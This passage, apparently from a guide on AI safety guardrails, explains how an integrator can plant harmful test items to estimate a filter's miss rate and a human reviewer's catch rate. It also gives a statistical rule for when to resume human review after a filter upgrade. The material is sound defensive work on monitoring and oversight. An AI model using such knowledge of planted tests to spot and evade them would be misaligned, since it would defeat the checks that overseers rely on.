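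Planted cases are harmful items that the integrator inserts. She can send them through the guardrail to estimate *m*, as in the earlier test with 50 harmful examples. To estimate *c*, she can take harmful messages that the guardrail has passed, add them to the review queue, and count how many the reviewer catches.

Anthropic's tester study planted one dangerous command in each session. A company could do the same with its own developers, preferably after telling them that it runs such tests. The planted commands must be harmless if approved and must not be easy to recognise as tests, or the results will measure how well developers spot them.

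The integrator should decide in advance which test result would restore the human check. Suppose she stopped reading passed messages because tests indicated that the filter misses at most 5% of attacks, and she sends 100 new planted attacks through it after each upgrade. A filter with a true miss rate of 5% would miss ten or more only about 3% of the time. If the upgraded filter misses ten or more, she should resume reading passed messages until she knows why.
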